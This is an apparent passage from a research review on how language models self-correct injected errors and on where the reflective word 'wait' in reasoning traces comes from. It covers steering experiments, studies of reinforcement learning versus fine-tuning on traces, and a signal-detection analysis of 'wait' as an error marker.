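The tested texts also all contain an error, so the results don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. That matters for budget forcing, a method that appends "Wait" to traces whether or not they are correct. "Wait" looks especially effective on SCLI5 because 142 of its 286 questions ask which of two numbers is larger or smaller, so a model that abandons the wrong number has only the right one left.

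### A direction for conversational role

The two placements of each error also allowed Tsui to look for a difference inside the network. At the last token of the error, Tsui recorded the model's activations in the internal and external conditions and averaged the difference over many examples:

d = (1/N) Σᵢ [hᵢ(internal) − hᵢ(external)]

The vector d is the conversational-role direction. Subtracting a multiple of d from the activations at that token is a form of steering. It leaves the text unchanged but makes the later layers' input for an internal error more like their input for an external one.

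Steering with d multiplied by 3 raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on internal errors in GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random vector of the same length left it at 1.9%, and steering in the opposite direction reduced it to zero. Although Tsui had computed d on GSM8K-SC, it also raised Llama's accuracy on the other two datasets, from 13.6% to 48.6% on one and from 2.0% to 13.4% on the other. Qwen2.5-7B improved less, and its result on SCLI5 was indistinguishable from that of random steering.

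If "Wait" worked by the same mechanism, appending it should shift the activations along d. Tsui measured a shift equivalent to a multiple of only 0.09 in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen, yet both models corrected many more errors after "Wait". The word therefore seems to work by a nearly independent mechanism, though the measurement covers only one layer in each of two small models, and the two effects could still combine in later layers.

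In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) also tested the role label but used the stricter measure of correction. They placed a false claim in a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In some conditions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool result or a stored memory. On maths problems, Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's reasoning, but did so in 60% of cases with a copy in a user message and 87% with a copy in memory.

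Repetition alone doesn't explain the difference. In Qwen2.5-72B, repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised explicit corrections by 7 percentage points, while a copy in memory raised them by 53. Final answers changed by at most 17 points in either direction. None of these changes was statistically significant, but with only 30 tasks per setting, the test could have missed a moderate change. The models often recalculated the right answer without mentioning the false claim.

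Chen and colleagues conclude that "Wait" is incidental and that the role label matters most. In their experiment, a user message beginning with "Wait" usually worked no better than the same message without it. But both messages had already changed the role label to the user's. Tsui appended "Wait" to the model's own output and kept the role the same, so the newer experiment doesn't show that the word was incidental in Tsui's.

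### Errors the model made itself

The 64.5% average is for errors that someone selected and placed in the text, so it doesn't estimate how often models miss their own mistakes in normal use. Tsui therefore collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them to the user's message.

The blind-spot formula is uninformative here because these cases were selected so that the model corrected none of the errors in its own output. The formula therefore gives 1 whenever the model catches any of them in the user's message. The share it catches there is more useful, and ranged from 4.3% to 10.8% depending on the model and dataset. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that the model had the knowledge to correct. For the remaining errors, the model may have lacked the knowledge or may have again failed to use it.

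The bound is imprecise because each estimate rests on 76 to 274 errors and has a 95% margin of error of 3 to 5 points. Some successes may also come from the model solving the problem again and happening to get it right, without noticing what was wrong in the first solution. Asking the original question again, without the faulty solution, would show how often this happens.

Agents that operate a computer recover from their own errors more often than models working through maths problems. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors (55%) in OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and from 66 of 201 errors (33%) in web tasks. An agent that opens the wrong menu can see the result on the screen, which is evidence that a model solving a maths problem lacks.

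### Errors in an unfinished solution

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about ordinary models in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then changed a number, an operator or a key phrase in this fragment, and the original model continued from the altered text.

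One problem stated that each pail holds 5 litres, but the altered fragment used 3. Qwen2.5-72B completed the calculation, noted in brackets that the correct figure was 5, and redid the step. In the fragment given to Gemma 2 27B, one person's weight was subtracted from another's instead of added. The model corrected the error without comment by writing the correct sum after the minus sign.

The table gives the percentage of right final answers with and without the alteration.

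| Model | GSM8K, unaltered | GSM8K, altered | MATH-500, unaltered | MATH-500, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| R1 (reasoning) | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

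Silver and colleagues describe the correction as robust, but on GSM8K only the two reasoning models recovered more than half the time. The three smallest models lost an average of 78 points. Ordinary models can evidently correct errors within a single response, but most still usually build on the mistake.

Silver and colleagues compare a model's performance after an error with its performance when there is no error, while Tsui compares it with performance when the user made the same error. Silver and colleagues did not test errors made by the user, so a model that solves 43% of altered problems can look capable in their study and still have a large blind spot by Tsui's measure. It might have solved nearly all of those problems if the error had come from the user.

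The errors also occur at different points in the response. A 100-token fragment typically stops in the middle of a calculation, so the model has to write more and may refer to the problem's numbers again. In SCLI5, the wrong answer is already complete, so the model can stop. Many of the altered numbers in the fragments also directly contradict the problem statement, which makes them easier to catch than a flaw in the method.

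Still, the studies partly agree where they test the same models. When the errors were in its own output, Llama 3.3 70B scored 27.5% on Tsui's GSM8K-SC and 43.1% in Silver and colleagues' test. Qwen2.5 72B scored 58.0% on the first and 41.8% on the second. Neither design was consistently easier, and much of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies use different baselines.

QwQ's result depended heavily on which model had written the fragment. When Llama 3.1 405B wrote it, QwQ's accuracy on altered GSM8K problems fell from 66.4% to 24.0%, while R1's fell only from 89.3% to 87.0%. Silver and colleagues found that QwQ often failed to start its usual checking when it continued text in another model's style.

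### Right answers after wrong traces

Reasoning models can also correct an error after the trace ends. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put an arithmetic error at the start of each trace and compared the trace's conclusion with the final answer. In one case, the error was 3 + 4 = 6. The trace of a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on R1's output concluded that the answer was $20, but the model then gave the correct final answer, $18.

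For three such models, 55 to 78% of GSM8K responses had a wrong trace and a right answer, and fewer than 6% contained an explicit correction. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, recovered within the trace in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and gave a right answer after an uncorrected trace in 20.1%. On MATH500, the figures were 81.9% and 10.8%.

A simple explanation is that the models ignored the trace and solved the problem again when writing the answer. Phan and colleagues tested this by hiding the question at that stage, and the pattern persisted. They interpret the pattern as hidden error detection. But a trace can contain enough correct information to recalculate the answer without the question, so the test doesn't fully rule out a fresh calculation.

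Such recoveries became rare when the models made their own errors. At most 1.9% of normal responses had a wrong trace and a right answer, partly because most normal traces were correct. On GSM8K, 17.5% of the 8-billion-parameter model's traces were wrong, and about 11% of those wrong traces still led to a right answer.

Part of the difference probably comes from the questions. An experimenter can inject an error into a problem the model would otherwise solve easily, but the model's own errors tend to occur on problems that are hard for it. A high rate of recovery from injected errors is therefore weak evidence that a model will correct its own errors.

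### Interventions throughout a reasoning trace

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on whether an error's position matters, in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They took correct traces from nine open reasoning models and intervened at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of each trace's length. Each model then continued each of its own altered traces eight times. They counted a trace as robust if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

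The problems covered mathematics, science and logic, and all nine models had already solved all of them. Two interventions were meant to be harmless, two added noise and three could mislead the model. The table gives the median change in trace length across the nine models, excluding the inserted text. The last column gives the average change in robustness on logic problems when the experimenters appended "Wait" after the intervention, with the value at 10% of the trace listed before the value at 90%.

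| Intervention | Change in length | Effect of "Wait", in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | +6% | +0.6, +0.1 |
| Paraphrase of the whole trace so far | −37% | +3.0, +0.2 |
| Unrelated Wikipedia text | +158% | +3.2, +1.4 |
| Random characters | +18% | +2.2, +0.7 |
| Wrong reasoning step | +16% | +0.9, +0.6 |
| Invented mathematical fact | +20% | +1.1, +0.4 |
| Start of an unrelated trace | +35% | +20.5, +6.7 |

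Most models recovered from nearly all the interventions. When the intervention came 30% of the way through the trace, robustness was 65% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on R1's traces, 94% for an 8-billion-parameter one and 99% for QwQ-32B. Some of the smallest model's failures would probably have happened without the intervention, because a model that solves a problem once may not solve it again.

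Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the trace. Robustness was 97% when QwQ-32B continued the smallest model's altered traces, and 67% when the smallest model continued QwQ-32B's.

Early interventions did more damage than late ones. One likely reason is that a late intervention leaves most of the correct solution in the context, so the model has less left to work out. The strongest models also recovered from repeated errors. EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B stayed above 99% accuracy after up to five wrong steps when they could reason between those steps.

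### Expressions of doubt and the style of the trace

Models often responded to an intervention with a phrase such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right." To measure this, von Recum and colleagues used a language model to classify the 20 sentences after the intervention. In undisturbed traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after noise or misleading text and returned to normal within about five sentences. These results describe how models respond to a disturbance. Whether "wait" can be used to detect injected errors is a separate question.

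Von Recum and colleagues give mixed evidence for their claim that doubt is a central recovery mechanism. Traces that ended in the right answer contained only slightly more doubt than the others. Models also wrote "Wait" after a correct step by another model, then confirmed that the step was right. "Wait" can therefore mark unfamiliar text as well as an error.

Appending "Wait" is a more direct test. It helped considerably after the start of an unrelated trace, where the model needed to return to the original problem, but added about one point or less after a wrong step or an invented fact. After these errors, the models were often already close to the maximum, so the word could add little. Tsui's ordinary models, by contrast, seldom corrected themselves without it.

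Paraphrasing caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, even though it kept the meaning. It reduced the share of sentences expressing doubt to 6.8% in the rewritten text, and the models continued in that style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of the sentences that followed. This fits the idea that doubt helps, but the paraphrase changed much more than doubt because it rewrote everything up to the cut, whereas the other interventions changed only the latest step.

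The first token may account for some of the shortening. In the published example, the paraphrase replaced "Okay, so I need to solve this problem" with "To solve this problem". Liu and colleagues had found that changing only "Okay" to "To" could make a trace much shorter. A cleaner test of the effect of doubt would remove the hedging phrases and leave the rest of the trace, including its opening, unchanged.

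Outliers also skew the average increase in length. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much after almost every intervention, including a correct step, so repairing errors can't explain its increase. Because of this model and one from Nvidia, the mean length rises after paraphrasing, although seven of the nine models wrote less. The typical model added far more text after an unrelated passage than after a false mathematical claim.

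### A spectral account of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. For each step, a matrix J describes how a small change in the model's activations affects the activations at the next step. The product of these matrices, F = J₁J₂…J_T, gives the effect over a longer text. The spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute value of F's eigenvalues. If ρ is below 1, repeatedly applying F makes any small disturbance fade, and if ρ is above 1, some disturbances grow.

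This much is standard linear algebra. In their theorem, Petrova and Vejsiu also claim that the blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1. The proof assumes that a model can't detect an error once its effect has grown. It also assumes that the effect of an error in the user's message doesn't grow this way, although the network processes the user's text and its own with the same weights. The proof therefore doesn't establish the link between ρ and self-correction.

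In Petrova and Vejsiu's second theorem, a marker such as "Wait" works if its relative effect on the activations, κ, exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). They derive the opposite inequality and then reverse it. For ρ of 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, and they call it vacuous. But these are exactly the values at which their first theorem predicts a blind spot. To reproduce Tsui's result for "Wait", they use ρ = 0.95, where their theory predicts no blind spot for the marker to remove.

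They estimate ρ at 1.31 and 1.22 for two ordinary language models, with blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5%, and at 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models, with blind spots of 9.8% and 7.4%. This is a correlation across four models whose training differs in many ways. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the main results table, which gives a baseline of 64.5% for the four models, the same as Tsui's average for 14 others. The four measured rates average 35.7%.

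## Counting "wait", tracing its origin and testing its link to errors

Reasoning models repair injected errors and write "wait" far more often than ordinary models do. According to a popular account, reinforcement learning produced both behaviors. The account goes back to R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made before R1 by applying zero-RL to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base.

### The "aha moment"

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) prints part of a solution that R1-Zero wrote midway through its training. The model had to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree equation and then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It returned to the original equation and squared both sides again. DeepSeek-AI presents the passage as a sign that rewards alone had taught the model to rethink its work. But the excerpt ends as the model considers squaring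 both sides a second time, just as it had before, so it doesn't show whether starting over helped.

DeepSeek-AI also counted how often ten words that suggest reflection, chosen by three people, appeared during training: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The words' combined count rose 5- to 7-fold. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

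The combined count is weak evidence because DeepSeek-AI didn't adjust it for length, as Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inherited, Not Invented*. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran both models on 500 problems from MATH. Correct solutions averaged 621 characters for the base model and 4,965 for R1-Zero. At a constant rate per character, that 8-fold increase in length would also raise the count 8-fold. The two studies may have used different problems, so this doesn't prove that the rate stayed flat, but length alone could explain a 5- to 7-fold rise in the count.

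Length can't explain the rise of "wait" itself, which started from almost nothing. But the timing of its spike may have another cause, because DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum output length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. It reports that accuracy and response length both jumped as a result.

Some of the growth in length may also come from the training algorithm. R1-Zero's algorithm, GRPO, generates a group of outputs for each question and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. In the version that Liu and colleagues analyzed, it then divides each output's contribution by its number of tokens, so each token of a wrong 4,000-token output receives a quarter of the penalty it would receive in a wrong 1,000-token output. Training therefore discourages long wrong outputs less than short ones, and wrong outputs tend to get longer. Removing the division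 stopped this growth in their experiments. DeepSeek-AI's published formula is written for whole outputs and doesn't show whether R1-Zero's training included the division.

### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, and found that it already reflects, which suggests that R1-Zero didn't learn to do so from rewards. One of the base model's solutions contains the words "Aha! I can use this". In another, it writes "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

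They left "wait" off their keyword list because it produced too many false positives, so they don't report how often the base model wrote it. They searched instead for 15 more specific terms, such as "recheck" and "think again", and also had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judge each response. A response counted only if both methods agreed. This removed cases such as "increase k and check again", where the model was describing a search and not doubting its work. It also removed a plain search through multiples of 4 that GPT-4o-mini had mistaken for reflection. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so reinforcement learning increased the behaviour, but more reflection doesn't necessarily mean more right answers.

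*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) looked for the behaviour even earlier, in 40 checkpoints saved during the pre-training of the open OLMo-2 models. The researchers gave each checkpoint a faulty solution, appended "Wait," and let it continue. Either another model had inserted the error or the checkpoint had made it itself. After only 198 billion tokens of training, a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint continued one solution with "Wait, we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8."

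Across the 240 combinations of checkpoint and dataset, which covered six datasets, models corrected at least one inserted error in 231 and at least one of their own errors in 154. A single success is very weak evidence, since the GSM8K set alone has 9,070 items and Essential AI counted every right answer as reflection even if the model never mentioned the mistake. The trend during training is better evidence. On GSM8K, the share of problems that a checkpoint solved while naming an error had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of training compute, compared with 0.01 for the share solved without naming one.

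Essential AI also compared "Wait," with no added text and with "Wait, I made a mistake" on a cleaned-up version of GSM8K. Accuracy after "Wait," closely followed the formula

A(wait) = e · A(mistake) + (1 − e) · A₀

Here e is the share of continuations after "Wait," that name an error, A(mistake) is the accuracy after the longer phrase, and A₀ is the share of problems solved with no added text and no mention of an error. With invented values of e = 0.4, A(mistake) = 0.6 and A₀ = 0.1, accuracy after "Wait," would be 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30. When a model treated "Wait," as a sign of an error, it did about as well as when the text stated that there was one; otherwise, the word barely improved accuracy. The problems themselves may explain part of this difference, because models may name errors mostly where the errors are easy to see.

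The experimenters supplied the "wait" in these tests. Base models can evidently use the word, but they may not often write it themselves.

Reflection in the base model also affects what reinforcement learning can achieve. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two 3-billion-parameter base models the same training on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, as in (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. Both scored low at first, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before training, Qwen checked its results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama.

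To test whether this difference mattered, they first fine-tuned Llama on example solutions that contained such behaviour. Llama then matched Qwen after reinforcement learning, even when all the examples ended in wrong answers. Fine-tuning on placeholder text of the same length left it at 30 to 35%. This is good evidence that the behaviour itself caused the improvement, though only for two small models and one game.

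Models can also self-correct without the usual wording. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried the next combination instead. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce R1-Zero's training in which the model learned complex self-correction without R1-Zero's "Wait, wait" tone. Evidence that reflection came before reinforcement learning therefore doesn't establish where the word "wait" came from.

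### Counting the word in 120 models

To trace the origin of "wait", Kou and colleagues collected 120 models, some released by developers and others trained for the study, and grouped them by training method. They sampled two to eight solutions per problem from MATH-500 and counted how often "wait" appeared per 1,000 generated tokens. They treated the word as absent if it appeared less than once per 20,000 tokens.

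They searched the finished text for every spelling, because "Wait,", "Wait" and "wait" can correspond to different tokens. During the zero-RL training of OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the combined rate for all spellings rose from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens, while the share written as "Wait," with a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%. Counting only "Wait," would have missed nearly the whole increase, because its rate rose only from about 4.4 to 4.7 per 1,000.

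The table shows some of their results, with the values before and after each stage of training.

| Model | Training stage | MATH-500 accuracy, % | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 10.8 → 91.4 | 0 → below 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Zero-RL | 16.9 → 76.0 | below 0.01 → 0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Zero-RL | 21.4 → 75.8 | 0 → below 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | Zero-RL | 71.2 → 79.0 | below 0.01 → 0.29 |
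| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on traces | 35.8 → 89.5 | below 0.01 → 3.25 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fine-tuning on traces | 82.0 → 93.0 | 0 → 1.56 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Mid-training | 0.1 → 35.7 | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Zero-RL | 52.3 → 84.9 | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B | Zero-RL | 65.8 → 76.4 | 4.95 → 6.62 |

Of 18 zero-RL runs that started from a base model that didn't use "wait", 17 ended with a model that still didn't use it. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points across the 18 runs. By contrast, 13 of 14 such base models began using "wait" after fine-tuning on reasoning traces. The exception, a model from Nvidia, mostly opened sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. The median rate across all 14 was 3.54 uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens.

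The most direct comparison is between two models built from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, trained by zero-RL, wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, fine-tuned on R1's traces, wrote it about 1,900 times as often. Their accuracy was similar, at 91.4% and 89.5%, so high accuracy on these problems doesn't require the word.

The gains in accuracy probably overstate how much reasoning the models learned. Qwen2.5-32B scored 10.8% with Open-Reasoner-Zero's prompt template but 35.8% with another. Liu and colleagues found a larger effect in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 0% on MATH-500 with R1's template and 69.0% with no template. Some of the training therefore only taught the models to answer in the expected format. This doesn't affect the count of "wait", but the 42.9-point gain isn't all new mathematical ability.

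The set of 18 runs also depends on a rule that Kou and colleagues added partway through, after some models had scored far below their published results. A released model counted only if it reached at least half its published accuracy in their evaluation and fewer than 20% of its responses hit the length limit. Without the rule, the word was still absent in 22 of 23 runs, so the rule didn't create the finding.

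### The exception

General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B is the only zero-RL model in the count that started writing "wait" after training. Its base model wrote the word once in 434,190 tokens, while the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly in sentences such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." Repeated runs with other sampling settings and seeds gave rates between 0.14 and 0.37, so the increase wasn't limited to one sample. The 0.29 rate is still only about a twelfth of the median for models fine-tuned on traces.

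Kou and colleagues suggest that this base model already had a latent ability to use "wait", because Qwen3's pre-training included a stage with more reasoning and synthetic data. This is plausible even if the base model rarely writes the word. R1-Zero's training generated 512 outputs per step. If a base model writes "wait" once in 434,190 tokens and its outputs average 1,000 tokens, 512 outputs would contain the word about once. Reinforcement learning can make such a rare word more frequent, but only if it appears in successful outputs.

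With the same recipe, the larger Qwen3-14B ended at a rate of 0.04, just below the threshold. In Kou and colleagues' own zero-RL run from Qwen3-4B, the rate rose from 0.02 to 0.08 early on and then fell back to 0.03. It is unclear why use of the word persisted in General-Reasoner but largely faded in this run.

### Where the word enters OLMo-3

Most developers release only finished models, but OLMo-3's developers published checkpoints from every stage of training. At the end of ordinary pre-training, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote "wait" 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. After mid-training, a shorter stage on more selective data that included reasoning traces, the rate was 4.03. The model was already using the word regularly before reinforcement learning began.

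Human annotators judged that 2 of 27 occurrences of "wait" from the first stage expressed reflection, compared with 15 of 27 after mid-training, so the rate of reflective use rose by a larger factor than the overall rate. But the first checkpoint solved only 0.1% of the problems, so it produced few real solutions in which it could have reconsidered anything.

The evidence on origins is also observational. Mid-training changed many things at once, and nobody trained a second OLMo-3 with the traces removed. Tsui's counts of markers in fine-tuning datasets also point to training data as the source, but they don't trace the word to particular examples either.

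Kou and colleagues can't say where R1-Zero's "wait" came from, because their reinforcement-learning evidence covers English-language mathematics and models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, whereas R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has more than 600 billion. Liu and colleagues found examples of DeepSeek-V3-Base writing the word, so reinforcement learning probably made it more frequent rather than introducing it. The size of the increase can't be determined without the base model's rate.

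Such comparisons are also getting harder with new models. All four Qwen3.5 base models tested already wrote "wait" 0.93 to 1.96 times per 1,000 tokens, so a high rate in a finished model isn't evidence that reinforcement learning produced it. The rate is also a poor guide to ability, because Qwen3.8-27B solved 96.4% of the problems while writing "wait" only 0.91 times per 1,000 tokens.

### What reinforcement learning does to an existing "wait"

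When a base model already writes "wait", the effect of reinforcement learning on how often it does so depends on the recipe. OLMo-3's released zero-RL recipe increased the rate about 2.5-fold, with a peak of 17.0 uses per 1,000 tokens before the final checkpoint. The recipe for Xiaomi's MiMo-7B increased it by about a third.

Kou and colleagues then trained the OLMo-3 base model with their own version of GRPO, which had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. After 400 steps, the rate was 0.81 times the base model's, compared with 1.58 times at the same point in OLMo-3's released run. With a small penalty, the rate was 0.97 times the base model's in all responses and 1.13 times in those that finished within the length limit. This result was inconclusive under the criteria they had set in advance.

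Reinforcement learning can even remove the word "wait". Kou and colleagues took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which didn't use the word, and fine-tuned it on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that opened with "Wait,". The model then wrote "wait" 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO, it didn't write the word once in about 3 million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

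The limit of 3,072 tokens could have caused the drop. Nearly half the fine-tuned model's responses hit it and so earned no reward, which favoured shorter solutions. Kou and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens and counted only finished responses. The rate still fell from 7.45 to below 0.01.

GRPO makes "wait" less probable if outputs with many "wait"s succeed less often than others for the same question. The word probably did little in the seeded solutions, since Kou and colleagues could put "Next," in the same places and still have a usable training set. "Next," also declined when seeded this way, but 12% of its uses remained. The experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning would remove a "wait" that regularly led to useful corrections.

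The word's use also changed in OLMo-3. Repetitions such as "Wait, wait" nearly doubled as a share of occurrences, and sentences beginning with the word shrank from an average of 11.8 words to 6.1. On one problem, the base model wrote "Wait, is that correct?", while the final model wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1." The final model's solution used "wait" 36 times, sometimes to introduce values that were already correct.

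### Testing "wait" as an alarm

A word that appears this often might have lost its connection with errors. Kou and colleagues predicted that it would and tested the prediction as follows:

1. Take the beginning of a solution in which every step is correct.
2. Make a copy with one injected arithmetic error.
3. Let the model continue both versions.
4. Record whether a marker appears within the next two sentences.

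The share of faulty versions followed by a marker is the hit rate, H. The share of correct versions followed by one is the false-alarm rate, F. A high hit rate alone means little, because a model that always wrote "wait" would have a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 100%. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into two separate measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The sensitivity d′ measures how well the marker distinguishes faulty text from correct text, and it is zero if the marker is equally common after both. The criterion c is lower when the model writes the marker more readily overall.

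For "wait" alone, OLMo-3's hit rate rose from 47.1% before zero-RL to 73.7% afterwards, and the false-alarm rate rose from 19.9% to 25.4%. The calculation is:

| | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before zero-RL | −0.07 | −0.85 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After zero-RL | 0.63 | −0.66 | 1.29 | 0.01 |

The prediction was wrong. The trained model wrote "wait" more readily, but the word also distinguished errors from correct steps better than before.

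In the main test, which counted any reconsideration marker, including "hmm" and "actually", d′ rose from 0.57 to 1.09 after training and c fell from 0.11 to −0.24. Sensitivity was lower than for "wait" alone both before and after training, so adding more words to the list made it a less precise signal of errors.

Such large changes didn't occur in every model. OLMo-3 Think received reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on traces, and its d′ for any marker rose only from 0.82 to 1.02, with little change in c. In the 32-billion-parameter version, d′ fell from 0.97 to 0.86, a difference small enough to be sampling error. The meaning of a "wait" therefore has to be measured separately for each model, and even each checkpoint.

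### What one "wait" reveals

The two rates allow a reader to calculate how much a "wait" should raise the estimated chance that the text just before it contains an error. Suppose that 10% of passages contain one. In 1,000 passages, 100 then have an error and 900 don't, and the measured rates give these results:

| | Before zero-RL | After zero-RL |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" after an error | 47 | 74 |
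| "Wait" after correct text | 179 | 229 |
| Chance of an error if "wait" follows | 21% | 24% |
| Chance of an error if no "wait" follows | 6.8% | 3.8% |

The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same result. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. After training, "wait" is 73.7/25.4 = 2.9 times as common after an error as after correct text, so the odds become 2.9 to 9, or a 24% chance. Before training, the ratio is 2.4 and the chance is 21%.

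A "wait" more than doubles the estimated chance that the preceding text contains an error, but about three in four still follow correct text. Training changed this estimate less than the rise in the hit rate suggests, because false alarms increased too. Training made a larger difference to the cases without a "wait", where the chance of an error falls to 3.8% for the trained model, compared with 6.8% for the base model.

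The 10% is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. If half the passages contained errors, a "wait" from the trained model would raise the chance of an error from 50% to 74%. A reader also cannot multiply the odds again for each additional "wait". Treating five of them as independent evidence would raise a 10% chance to 96%, yet the trained model wrote 36 in a solution that reached the right answer. A model that has just written "wait" may be more likely to write it again.

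The test also covers only injected arithmetic errors. Models may react differently to errors they make themselves, or to a flawed method in which every calculation is correct. In experiments by von Recum and colleagues, models also wrote "Wait" after a correct step written by another model, so the false-alarm rate can depend on who wrote the preceding text.

### Sampling settings and prompts

The counts depend heavily on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1.0, OLMo-3's final zero-RL checkpoint wrote "wait" about 12 times per 1,000 tokens. At 0.6, it wrote it 76.5 times, compared with 5.1 for its base model. Training therefore increased the rate about 2.5-fold at 1.0 and 15-fold at 0.6. At the lower temperature, 29.1% of the trained model's responses reached the length limit. Long repetitive passages may account for many of the extra "wait"s, so it helps to report finished responses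 separately.

The prompt can make a model almost stop using "wait". On GSM8K, OLMo-3's rate of "wait" rose from 4.62 to 17.10 with zero-RL. On MMLU-Pro, where the prompt included five example solutions, it rose only from 0.03 to 0.22. Someone who had tested only MMLU-Pro would have concluded that the base model did not use "wait" and that reinforcement learning had introduced it.

A base model tested with a single prompt might still use "wait" under another, which weakens any claim that the model lacks the word. Kou and colleagues checked five other benchmarks for one of the 17 runs that support the main finding. That run, zero-RL from Qwen2.5-7B, left "wait" almost completely absent on all five.

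### When a language model does the labelling

Deciding whether a sentence revises an earlier step takes judgement, unlike counting a word. Researchers often give that task to a language model, as Gandhi and colleagues did with GPT-4o-mini. Kou and colleagues tested two such judges on 60 sentences that OLMo-3 wrote, some before zero-RL and some late in it. Ten annotators with PhD-level training discussed the sentences and agreed on a label for each, without seeing any suggested answers. The table shows the estimated share of sentences that revise an earlier step.

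| Labelled by | Before zero-RL | Late in zero-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 12.9% |

According to the human panel, revisions became much more common. Qwen2.5-7B's labels show the opposite trend because it labeled far too much of the base model's text as revision. The human figure for late training is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 36.0%, but even the lower end is above 1.3%.

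Cohen's kappa, the usual check for a judge, would not have exposed this problem because it pools all the sentences, and Qwen2.5-7B's errors were concentrated at one end of the comparison. Kappa measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.71 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.64 for Qwen2.5-7B, so the two judges looked about equally reliable. A researcher measuring a trend should have people label a sample from each checkpoint and compare the judge's error rates between checkpoints.

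## Judging whether a "wait" leads to a changed or better answer

Hit rates and false-alarm rates measure how well a "wait" signals an error in the text before it, but not what the model does next. The model may fix the error, abandon a good answer, repeat a calculation or carry on as before.

### Four things a "wait" can introduce

To see how a "wait" affected the answer, an experimenter can cut the trace just before the word and ask the model for an immediate answer, then do the same after the passage the word introduces. The examples and probabilities below are invented.

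| What follows "wait" | Example | Leading answer before | Leading answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correction | "Wait, Elizabeth II died in September 2022." | Elizabeth, 90% | Charles, 90% |
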